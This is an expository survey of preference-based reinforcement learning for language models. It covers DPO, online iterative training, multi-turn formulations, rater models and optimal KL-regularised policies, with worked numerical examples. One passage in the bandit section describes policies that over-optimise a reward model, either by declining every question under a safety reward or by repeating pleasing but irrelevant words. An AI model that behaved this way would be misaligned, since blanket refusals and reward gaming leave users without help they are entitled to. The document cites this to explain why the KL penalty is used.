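# Online reinforcement learning from preferences over multi-turn interactions: optimal policies and algorithms

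## Learning from preferences when there is only one reply

Reinforcement learning from preferences trains a model on judgements about which of two outputs is better. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers use this method to make its replies more helpful or safer. A model that holds a conversation or calls tools such as a search engine makes a series of decisions, but the judge may compare only the finished interactions. Training is *online* when the model keeps producing new outputs to compare while it learns. Theorists study which behaviour is best given such judgements and which algorithms find it.

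Most of that theory grew out of a simpler case with one prompt, one reply and one verdict. The multi-turn methods extend the formulas from this case, but some steps that are easy with a single prompt stop working when the interaction branches.

### From comparisons to a reward

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a complete reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities. The model is therefore a *policy* $\pi(y|x)$, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible reply.

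*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) traces learning from relative judgements back to research on "duelling bandits", and credits Christiano and colleagues with bringing it to the attention of deep reinforcement learning researchers in 2017. Christiano also co-wrote the papers that applied it to text summarisation from 2019. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project made it a standard part of building chat models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare replies because they struggle to give accurate absolute scores and find it easier to pick the better of two.

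*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the standard three-stage sequence. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good example replies. The resulting model usually serves as the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the later stages. Second, this model writes pairs of replies to the same prompts, people mark the better reply in each pair, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its replies score well on the reward model.

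The reward model needs an assumption about how choices arise. The Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, supposes that each reply has a hidden utility $u(x,y)$ and that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(u(x,y_1) - u(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two replies have equal utility, each wins half the time. A reply with a one-unit advantage wins 73.1% of the time, and a reply with a three-unit advantage wins 95.3% of the time. Most machine-learning papers call $u$ the reward. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to minimise $-\log\sigma(u(x,y_w)-u(x,y_l))$, averaged over the data, where $y_w$ is the winning reply and $y_l$ the losing one.

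The formula depends only on differences in utility. Adding ten to the utility of every reply to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of utility. The assumption is also a simplification, because no utility function fits some patterns of preference, such as a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

A policy that chases the reward model's score and nothing else tends to go wrong. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a reward for safety, whose maximiser tends to decline every question; other policies learn to repeat pleasing but irrelevant words. The reward model learned from replies of a certain kind, and its scores mean less the further the policy moves from them. The third stage therefore maximises utility minus a penalty:

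$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[u(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on replies that the reference rarely gives. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate. Rafailov and colleagues point out that it also preserves variety, because without it the policy can collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

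For years the usual way to maximise $J$ was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO samples replies, scores them, and raises the probability of those that did better than expected, using clipping to limit how much each update can change the policy. It keeps up to four networks in memory (the policy, the reference, the reward model and a critic that predicts scores), and Dong and colleagues describe it as hard to tune.

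### Why this is a bandit problem

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a context, picks one action, and observes an outcome. The next context doesn't depend on that action. Xiong and colleagues put RLHF in this form: the prompt is the context, the complete reply is the action, and prompts come from a fixed distribution that the replies cannot influence. Their version differs from the textbook one in two ways. The feedback compares two actions in the same context, and the KL penalty makes the best policy a random one, whereas in an ordinary bandit the learner should always take the best action for the context.

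A conversation fits this setup only if it is stopped at one point and all the earlier messages are treated as the prompt. In an example that Xiong and colleagues reproduce from Anthropic's dialogue data, a user asks how to get a girlfriend to cook more, the assistant suggests complimenting the food, and the user agrees to do that more often. The annotator then compares two candidates for the assistant's next message. The comparison does not include anything the user would have written afterwards. Training on it also treats the assistant's earlier message as fixed, although the same model may have to write such messages when it is used.

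### The best policy for a single reply

The objective $J$ has an exact solution. Take one prompt $x$ and suppose the policy may assign any probabilities it likes to the replies. Define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the utility gives

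$$u(x,y) = \beta\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big].$$

Now put this expression for $u$ into the objective. The reference policy drops out, and for this prompt what remains is

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy and its score is $\beta\log Z(x)$. The policy $\pi^*$, called the *Gibbs policy*, is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of utility divided by $\beta$. The score $\beta\log Z(x)$ matters later because the corresponding quantity in a conversation measures the value of a state.

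For example, suppose there are two possible replies with utilities 1 and 0, each with reference probability 0.5, and let $\beta = 1$. Then $Z = 0.5e + 0.5 = 1.859$, and the best policy gives the first reply probability $0.5e/1.859 = 0.731$ and the second 0.269.

| Policy | Probability of better reply | Expected utility | KL from reference | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
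| Always the better reply | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 |
| Gibbs policy | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |

At $\beta = 1$, always giving the better reply scores worse than no training, because the penalty exceeds the gain in utility. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 reverses this, and the Gibbs policy then picks the better reply 99.995% of the time. At $\beta = 10$, it does so only 52.5% of the time. The Gibbs policy's probability of 0.731 at $\beta = 1$ is also the Bradley–Terry probability that the first reply wins, but only because $\beta = 1$ and the reference probabilities are equal.

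For a real model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible reply. PPO gets round this by approaching the optimum through sampling.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found another way round. They read the formula backwards: if a utility determines a best policy, then a policy determines a utility, up to the unknown term $\beta\log Z(x)$. Write $\rho_\pi(x,y)$ for the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$, which measures how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference on one reply. Substitute the expression for $u$ into the Bradley–Terry model and the difference between two replies to the same prompt becomes

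$$u(x,y_1)-u(x,y_2) = \beta\big[\rho_{\pi^*}(x,y_1) - \rho_{\pi^*}(x,y_2)\big] + \underbrace{\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log Z(x)}_{=\,0}.$$

The normalising constant cancels because both replies share a prompt. In the small case, the two log-ratios are $\log(0.731/0.5) = 0.380$ and $\log(0.269/0.5) = -0.620$. Each is below the true utility by 0.620, which is $\log Z$, so their difference is 1, the same as the difference between the true utilities.

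What is left contains only probabilities that a language model can report. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_\pi(x,y_w) - \rho_\pi(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

This is the reward model's loss, with the policy's log-ratios in place of utilities. Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, by an amount that depends on how wrongly the policy currently ranks the pair. Training uses no separate reward model and no sampling.

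If annotators compare the two replies of the small case many times, the first wins 73.1% of the comparisons, and the loss is lowest when the policy gives that reply probability 0.731. DPO thus finds the Gibbs policy without being given any utilities. This result requires many comparisons. With only one, the loss keeps falling as the winner's probability approaches 1, whatever the value of $\beta$.

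The $\beta\log Z$ terms cancel only because both replies answer the same prompt. If $y_1$ answered one prompt and $y_2$ another, $\beta\log Z(x_1) - \beta\log Z(x_2)$ would stay in the formula, and nobody could compute it. This condition fails in multi-turn conversations, because two conversations that start from the same question diverge after the first exchange, and each later message responds to a different history.

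DPO performed well against PPO in its first tests. Its summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's, with GPT-4 as the judge and each method at its best sampling temperature. The models had at most six billion parameters, and both methods learned from comparisons that others had already collected.

### Where the comparisons come from

Training is *offline* when it uses a fixed dataset collected in advance, and *online* when the data include samples from intermediate versions of the model. People often blur the distinction between online and *on-policy* training, which *BPO* (2024) defines as the special case of online training in which every sample comes from the policy being trained. A model that learns from replies it wrote a hundred updates ago is online but slightly off-policy. Usage varies, and Xiong and colleagues reserve "online"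 for methods that ask for new human labels, so they count PPO with a fixed reward model as offline even though it continually samples fresh replies.

The argument against offline data is that it covers too few of the replies a trained policy will produce. Xiong and colleagues note that PPO can move a model to a KL divergence above 25 from its starting point. Replies typical of the new policy are then roughly $e^{25}$ times more likely under it than under the old one, so a dataset sampled from the old policy will contain almost none of them.

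Online iterative DPO, the standard online method in the bandit setting, deals with this by alternating between collection and training. In the version of Dong and colleagues, one round goes as follows:

1. Run DPO on all comparisons gathered so far, with the supervised model as reference.
2. Draw a fresh batch of prompts and sample several replies to each from the current policy, half at a higher temperature for variety.
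3. Rank the replies with a reward model and store the best and the worst as a new pair.

They ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4's, the supervised model won 10.2% of comparisons, offline DPO 22.5% and iterative DPO 31.3%. Holding the reference fixed matters because if each round takes the previous round's model as its reference, the small moves away from it that the penalty permits add up. As Xiong and colleagues observe, the procedure then in effect maximizes utility without the penalty.

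Some of that gain could come from the reward model, which had learned from a broad mix of public preference data. Xiong and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, using a large reward model in place of a human both to label pairs and to grade the results. Offline DPO received 77,000 labelled pairs. The iterative version started with 25,000 and used the other 52,000 labels on its own new replies. Offline DPO scored 2.15 and the iterative version 2.67, compared with 0.27 for the supervised model, so fresh comparisons helped more for the same number of labels. But a third method reached 2.59 without new labels from the large reward model, by fitting its own reward model to the offline pairs and using it to select from newly sampled replies.

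Online methods seem to outperform offline ones partly because they train on fresh data and partly because a separate preference model labels that data. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) attributes the advantage largely to on-policy sampling. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) gave offline and iterative DPO the same starting data, and the iterative version still won. Relabelling cannot add information that the original comparisons lacked, but they explain the result by arguing that a preference model learns more from the same pairs than a policy does. Their preference model judged newly generated replies more accurately than the DPO policy's implicit utilities did, and an offline method trained on the model's predicted probabilities performed about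 as well as iterative DPO.

The sampled replies need to be recent, but they can be somewhat stale. At one extreme, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a method in which the current model writes two replies at every training step and another language model picks the better one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the replies. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, offline DPO solved 53.7%, DPO with a refresh every 100 updates 58.9%, and DPO with a refresh at every update 58.7%. The difference between the last two is within the margin of error. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that replaces the critic by scoring each reply against the average of a group of replies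 to the same prompt, reached 58.1%. For open-ended instructions, training was unstable with a refresh every 100 updates but worked with one every five or ten.

Current work builds on the methods of 2017 to 2024. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) describes asynchronous reinforcement learning as the setup used in practice for agents that call tools. Many machines generate long episodes with slightly outdated copies of the model while the learner keeps updating, so training is online but almost never exactly on-policy. The usual algorithms either clip their updates, as PPO does, or compare groups of replies, as GRPO does.

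## What is compared when an interaction has many turns

In a conversation, the user's next message responds to what the assistant wrote, so the interaction is not a bandit problem. The standard description is a Markov decision process, which specifies who acts when and what can follow each action, but not what a rater should compare. Researchers have used judgements of finished conversations, single turns and stretches of several turns. Training can go wrong if it relies on a false assumption about what the raters based their judgements on.

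### States, turns and transitions

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, give a definition general enough for both chat and tool use. An interaction has at most $H$ turns, and $H$ is its *horizon*. It begins with a prompt $x$ from a distribution $d_0$, and this prompt is the first state, $s_1$. At turn $h$:

1. The model reads the state $s_h$ and samples a turn $a_h \sim \pi(\cdot|s_h)$, which is a complete message or tool call.
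2. The user or tool returns an observation $o_h \sim T_h(\cdot|s_h,a_h)$.
3. The next state is the old one with both additions, $s_{h+1} = (s_h, a_h, o_h)$.

The distribution $T_h$ is the *transition*. Nothing follows the last turn, so a trajectory is $\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, o_{H-1}, a_H)$, and its probability is

$$d_0(x)\,\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi(a_h|s_h)\,\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}T_h(o_h|s_h,a_h).$$

Training can change only the factors that contain $\pi$. When $H=1$, there are no transitions, so the process reduces to the bandit problem. The definition also covers interactions of different lengths if those that end early move to a final state and stay there until turn $H$.

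"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, which holds automatically here because the state contains the whole history. Yuan and Xie (2026) argue in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* that this choice of state is wasteful. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a four-billion-parameter model scored 76.1% after training when it received the current board, but 2.5% when it received the starting position and its own earlier moves. A board holds everything that matters for the next move, but a conversation has no obvious equivalent, so most work on dialogue keeps the full history.

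### Tokens, tools and users

The same definition covers quite different situations, depending on what counts as an action and where the observations come from.

Each token of a single reply can be treated as an action. The state is then the prompt plus the tokens so far, and each action adds a token. The transition is *deterministic* because the current state and the action fix the next state. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, point out that their multi-turn theory also covers this case. It is still a problem with one reply, though. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, regard token-by-token generation as a practical way to choose one action from an enormous set, since the user reacts only to the finished reply. A process can also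 have both token-level actions and multiple turns. In Yuan and Xie's version, every token is an action, and after the last token of a reply the transition adds the user's next message.

When the model uses tools, the trajectory includes text that the model did not write. A Python interpreter normally returns the same output each time it runs the same program, so the transition is again deterministic. The model may still be unable to predict the output, which is usually why it runs the program. Identical tool calls can also give different results. A web search can return different pages on different days, and a slow program may time out on one run and finish on the next.

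In conversation, transitions are *stochastic* because the same message can draw different replies. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2024) models the user's next message as a random draw that depends on the conversation so far. A comparison of two trajectories from the same prompt therefore partly reflects which replies the user happened to give, whereas with deterministic transitions it would be equivalent to comparing two sequences of decisions.

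Suppose a user asks how to cancel a subscription but does not name the service. The assistant can give general instructions at once or ask which service. If it asks, the user names the service with probability 0.8 and leaves with probability 0.2. If the user names the service, the assistant can give exact steps or a vague reply. So $H=2$, and there are four possible trajectories.

| Trajectory | Utility |
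|---|---|
| General instructions at once | 1 |
| Question, user names the service, exact steps | 2 |
| Question, user names the service, vague reply | 0 |
| Question, user leaves | 0 |

Whether the question is a good turn depends on what the assistant will do next. Suppose the reference policy chooses between the two available turns with equal probability in each state. If the assistant always follows its question with exact steps, asking has an expected utility of $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$, which is better than giving the general instructions. If it follows up as the reference policy does, asking has an expected utility of only $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$, which is worse. These expected utilities are *Q-values* of the question, leaving out KL penalties for now.

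### What the feedback attaches to

Comparing trajectories is older than chat models. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to Jain and colleagues (2013) and Christiano and colleagues (2017), whose paper popularised the assumption that people choose between segments of behaviour according to the total reward in each. Later theorists studied learners that receive one comparison per complete episode and bounded how much these learners lose while learning. Shi and colleagues allow the utility to depend on the whole trajectory, so it need not be a sum of rewards for separate turns.

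For conversations, Lang and colleagues run two interactions from the same initial prompt and ask which final state is better. The final state contains the whole conversation, so the rater is comparing conversations. Their preference function $\mathcal{P}$ has to satisfy only one condition, symmetry:

$$\mathcal{P}(\tau \succ \tau') = 1 - \mathcal{P}(\tau' \succ \tau).$$

This allows preferences to form cycles. For their mathematics agents, Xiong and colleagues add the Bradley–Terry assumption, so that the probability of preferring $\tau$ to $\tau'$ becomes $\sigma(u(\tau)-u(\tau'))$. Their utility $u$ can be any function of the trajectory, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, or the lowest mark that a step-checking model gives to any step. Gao and colleagues instead assume a numerical score for each finished conversation and take it from existing reward models. The remaining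 option is to compare two candidates for the next turn, as in the Anthropic dialogue data.

| What the feedback attaches to | The rater's task | What unlimited feedback can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Two finished conversations, any symmetric preference function | Read both and pick one | How often each conversation beats each other one, with no common scale |
| Two finished trajectories, Bradley–Terry utility | Read both and pick one | The utility of each trajectory, up to a constant for each prompt |
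| One finished conversation, numerical score | Give numbers on a consistent scale | The expected score of any conversation |
| Two candidate turns in one state | Read the shared history and pick the next turn | A score for each turn, up to a constant for each state; its meaning depends on how far ahead the rater looks |

The Bradley–Terry assumption matters more when outcomes are random. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) consider a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins $r$ or loses 10 with equal chances. The gamble is worth taking if $r$ is above 10. A rater who never makes a mistake ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whether $r$ is 9 or 11, so perfect rankings of outcomes cannot determine which action is best. Under Bradley–Terry, the rater sometimes picks the worse outcome, and the frequency of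 these reversals shows how far apart their values are. Similarly, in the subscription example, the learner must know how much better exact steps are than general instructions, as well as how often users leave, to decide whether to ask.

*Iterative Policy Optimization*, a 2025 paper on training from logged conversations, argues that pairwise preferences over long conversations are often impractical to collect, and instead scores new candidate replies without continuing the conversation. A single preference between whole conversations also has to cover many turns. Two conversations that began with the same question may have gone in different directions by turn $k$. *RTPO* (2026) points out that the difference between their outcomes then combines the merit of turn $k$ with the effects of earlier turns and later chance. A fair comparison of two alternatives for a turn starts both from the same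 state.

Such tests are easy to run on language models because a program can give the model the same partial conversation twice. Gao and colleagues sample two different turns from a shared state and let the current policy finish both conversations. On average, the difference between the final scores equals the difference between the turns' Q-values. In the example, suppose the assistant always follows its question with exact steps. In a single test, there is then a 0.8 probability that the conversation with the question scores 1 higher than the one with general instructions, and a 0.2 probability that it scores 1 lower. The average difference is 0.6, which equals the difference between the Q-values.

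### A rater who cannot see the user's answer

Labels on single turns are quicker to collect and hold the state fixed, but the rater has to decide before the user has reacted. Lang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. Raters normally want a direct answer, and unless they see the user's reply and what the chatbot does with it, they find it hard to tell whether a clarifying question would be better.

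In the subscription example, a rater who counts only the help each response gives immediately scores the general instructions 1 and the question 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this rater picks the question 26.9% of the time. Training on these labels would discourage an assistant from asking the question, even if it would have used the answer well.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tested a remedy on short factual questions, many of them ambiguous. Many of the questions had several acceptable answers in the data, and they treated each answer as the one a different user wanted. A language model played these users and replied to each clarifying question, and then the assistant answered. They labeled as preferred the clarifying question that led to the right answer for the most users. The rival method ranked the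 same candidate questions with an off-the-shelf reward model trained on over 3.8 million single-turn preferences. Both methods then used DPO. The scores below are F1, which measures the overlap between the answers given and those wanted.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| DPO on single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
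| DPO on labels that include the next exchange | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The labels that took later turns into account led to scores 4.4 to 5.6 points higher. Every candidate was a question, so these results concern which question to ask. Zhang, Knox and Choi also trained a model to choose between asking and answering. With Llama 2, it scored 24.3, compared with 21.1 for a model that always answered immediately.

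The experiment only partly supports the objection to single-turn labels. The labels based on later turns were made using the correct answers, which the off-the-shelf reward model did not have, and this may explain some of the gain. Considering later turns also did not always help. When the researchers ranked questions by the probability that the assistant would then assign to the correct answers, Llama 2 scored 27.2, below the 28.3 for single-turn labels. No human raters took part, so the researchers' claim that people rate clarifying questions lower remains a conjecture.

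Other groups have used the same idea in more general methods. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores a turn by simulating how the conversation might continue and applying a conversation-level reward to the simulated conversation. *RLHS* (2025) shows evaluators simulated consequences of an AI consultant's advice before they judge it. In simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, this produced more useful advice than immediate feedback did, and users stayed satisfied. Both methods depend on how well the simulation matches real users.

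### Judging a turn by its long-run value

All of this assumes that raters ignore where a turn is likely to lead. But people can often recognise a good question before anyone answers it. If raters do consider where a turn is likely to lead, single-turn labels already contain information about the rest of the conversation. Researchers have proposed different models of how people compare two segments, each made up of one or more turns.

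The *summed-reward* model, also called partial return, gives each turn a reward $r(s,a)$. The rater adds up the rewards in each segment, and the difference between the totals goes into the logistic function. Knox and colleagues proposed the *regret* model in 2022 because summed reward does not account for where a segment begins and ends. In one example, a car drives towards a wall but has not yet hit it, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher total so far, but most people would prefer the second car's driving.

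Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected total of later rewards from state $s$ under the best policy, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the same quantity after a particular turn. The *advantage* of the turn is $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. It is zero for a best turn and negative for any other, and regret is the advantage with its sign reversed. For two segments $\zeta$ and $\zeta'$, the regret model is

$$P(\zeta \succ \zeta') = \sigma\Big(\sum_{(s,a)\in\zeta} A^*(s,a) - \sum_{(s,a)\in\zeta'} A^*(s,a)\Big).$$

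When transitions are deterministic, $Q^*(s,a)$ equals the turn's reward plus the value of the next state. The values of the intermediate states then cancel, and the advantages in a segment add up to

$$\sum r(s,a) + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}}).$$

If transitions are deterministic and both segments begin in the same state and run to the end of the interaction, the regret model gives the same probabilities as the summed-reward model. This is because the segments' starting values are equal and their final values are zero. Complete tool-use trajectories with deterministic outputs satisfy these conditions, but conversations with a stochastic user and isolated turns do not.

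The subscription example has $V^* = 1.6$ at the start. The question has advantage 0 and the general instructions have advantage $-0.6$. The two models predict these choices:

| Comparison | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Question and exact steps preferred to general instructions | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Question and departing user preferred to general instructions | 26.9% | 64.6% |
| Question and exact steps preferred to question and departing user | 88.1% | 50.0% |
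| Question alone preferred to general instructions alone | 26.9% | 64.6% |

A rater who follows the regret model does not blame the assistant when the user leaves, because asking was the right decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the design of the rating interface affects which they judge. Anyone who collects labels on conversations with real users would therefore benefit from telling raters which to judge.

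The same researchers tested both models on human choices. Fifty people learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, with rewards in dollars, and gave 1,812 preferences between pairs of short segments. The regret model predicted these choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for random guessing. This is good evidence that people consider what could happen after a segment ends. But the grid was deterministic, so the experiment could not show how people treat luck, and steering a van is very different from judging dialogue.

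Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited regret-based preferences identify the best policies, whereas preferences based on summed reward may not. This matters for chat because adding the same constant to the reward for every turn can change the best policy without changing any comparison between segments of equal length. A bonus for each turn favors longer conversations, and a penalty favors shorter ones. We therefore cannot tell from such comparisons whether an extra question is worth the time.

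In 2023 Knox and colleagues worked out what this means for ordinary chat training, which maximises the learned score one reply at a time. If the raters judge by summed reward, this procedure ignores everything after the next reply, which nobody has justified. If they judge by regret, the learned score is the advantage, and choosing the turn with the highest advantage in every state is the best long-run policy. The assistant in the example would then ask its question without planning. Single-turn training could therefore produce far-sighted behaviour if the raters considered later turns when making their comparisons.

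Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, turned the regret model into a training method. When the objective includes a KL penalty, the best policy satisfies

$$A^*(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)},$$

where $A^*$ now takes the penalties into account. (They derive the result for a bonus on randomness and note that it extends to a reference policy.) In the earlier case with a single reply, the better reply's log-ratio of 0.380 was its advantage: its utility minus the value of the prompt. This advantage is positive because the best policy under a penalty still gives the worse reply some of the time.

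Replacing the advantages with the log-ratios gives a preference model that contains only policies, which the learner can fit directly to compared segments. The method recovers the best policy if it has unlimited regret-based preferences. The segments may start in different states because the advantage already has the value of the state subtracted from it. DPO does not allow this when comparing replies. Raters must therefore allow for how promising each starting state was. Hejna and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot manipulation, where it matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning.

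The regret model depends on raters accurately forecasting how users will respond. A rater might believe that only 20% of users would name the service when asked. This rater would value the question at 0.4 and the general instructions at 1, so the advantages would be $-0.6$ and 0, and the rater would pick the general instructions 64.6% of the time. An assistant that treats these labels as reflecting true advantages learns not to ask, although 80% of users would have answered.

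Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed a model that allows for such mistakes. It scores a segment by its *bootstrapped return*, $\sum r(s,a) + V(s_{\text{end}})$, where $V$ is the rater's estimate of the reward that will follow and may be wrong. The learner fits $r$ and $V$ as separate functions, so that mistaken beliefs about the future affect $V$ and not $r$, which represents what the rater wants. The paper proves that this separation works under two axioms. The more demanding one requires the rater's choices to fit one consistent picture of how the future unfolds. Fitting this model still recovers a suitable reward if raters judge segments by summed reward, but fitting a summed-reward model to raters who look ahead generally does not. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same formula for choices between partial trajectories.

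Correcting for false beliefs brings back some of the work that the regret model avoided, because the learner gets a reward function and still has to find a policy that earns the reward with real users. To find that policy, it has to learn how often those users answer.

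## The best policy when trajectories have a hidden utility

If a learner knows the utility $u(\tau)$ of every trajectory and the probability of every reply a user or tool might give, finding the best policy is a planning problem with an exact solution. Nobody can compute that solution for a real language model, but most algorithms that train on comparisons between trajectories start from its form.

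### The objective

In their work on mathematics agents, Xiong and colleagues extend the single-reply objective by charging the KL penalty at every turn:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[u(\tau)-\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_h)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s_h)\big)\Big].$$

The average is over trajectories that the policy produces, so the penalty in each state is weighted by how often interactions reach that state. When $H=1$, the formula reduces to the single-reply objective.

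Yuan and Xie write the penalty differently, as $\beta$ times the average of one log-ratio for the whole trajectory. The two versions are equal. Let $P_\pi(\tau)$ be the probability of a trajectory under $\pi$, and $P_{\text{ref}}(\tau)$ its probability under the reference. Both contain the same prompt probability and the same transition probabilities, which cancel in the ratio:

$$\log\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi(a_h|s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h|s_h)}.$$

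Averaging the right-hand side over trajectories from $\pi$ gives the sum of KL divergences in $J$. The cancellation works only because the user and the tools behave the same way whichever policy they interact with.

### Two turns

Take an interaction with two turns and start from the second. Once the state $s_2$ has arisen, the first turn and its penalty are in the past, so the model faces a single prompt $s_2$ and has to choose one reply. The best policy there is the Gibbs policy of the utility, and its score is

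$$V(s_2)=\beta\log\sum_{a_2}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_2|s_2)\,e^{u(s_2,a_2)/\beta}.$$

This is the term $\beta\log Z$ from the single-reply case, and it now measures what the state $s_2$ is worth. A first turn $a_1$ leads to different states depending on the reply $o_1$, so its own worth is the average

$$Q(x,a_1)=\mathbb{E}_{o_1\sim T_1(\cdot|x,a_1)}\big[V(s_2)\big].$$

Given the optimal second-turn policy, the first-turn policy must maximise the expected value of $Q(x,a_1)$ minus the first-turn KL penalty. This is the single-reply problem with $Q$ in place of $u$, so the solution is the Gibbs policy of $Q$.

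In the subscription example, general instructions have utility 1, exact steps after a question have utility 2, and every other outcome has utility 0. The user answers the question with probability 0.8. The reference policy chooses each available action with equal probability in each state, and $\beta=1$.

1. If the user answers, the best policy gives exact steps with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)=0.881$. Its expected utility is 1.762 and its penalty 0.328, so the state is worth 1.434.
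2. If the user leaves, no choice remains, and the state is worth 0.
3. The question has a Q-value of $0.8\times1.434=1.147$, and the general instructions have a Q-value of 1.
4. The best policy therefore asks with probability $e^{1.147}/(e^{1.147}+e)=0.537$.

The penalty weight affects this first choice in two ways. A smaller $\beta$ makes the policy respond more strongly to differences in Q-values, and it also raises the Q-value of the question, because the assistant can then follow up well at a smaller penalty. At $\beta=0.1$ the question has a Q-value of 1.545, and the policy asks it 99.6% of the time. At $\beta=2$ its Q-value is only 0.992, slightly less than that of the general instructions, so the policy asks slightly less often than the reference policy does. The two Q-values switch order at a $\beta$ of about 1.9.

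### Any number of turns

The same steps work for any horizon. *Backward induction* solves the last turn first and then moves towards the prompt, one turn at a time:

$$Q_H(s,a)=u(s,a),\qquad Q_h(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim T_h(\cdot|s,a)}\big[V_{h+1}(s,a,o)\big]\quad\text{for } h<H,$$

$$V_h(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{Q_h(s,a)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(a|s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{(Q_h(s,a)-V_h(s))/\beta}.$$

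At the last turn, the state and the action together make up the whole trajectory, so $u(s,a)$ means $u(\tau)$. The best multi-turn policy is a Gibbs policy in every state, with Q-values as the scores. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, comparisons determine the utility only up to a constant for each prompt. This is enough to determine $\pi^*$, because adding a constant shifts every $Q$ and $V$ after the prompt by the same amount, which cancels in $\pi^*$.

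Researchers call $V$ a *soft* value because it lies between the average of $Q$ under the reference policy and the largest $Q$ among the turns that policy can produce. It approaches the average as $\beta$ grows and the maximum as $\beta$ shrinks. Planning without a penalty uses the maximum throughout.

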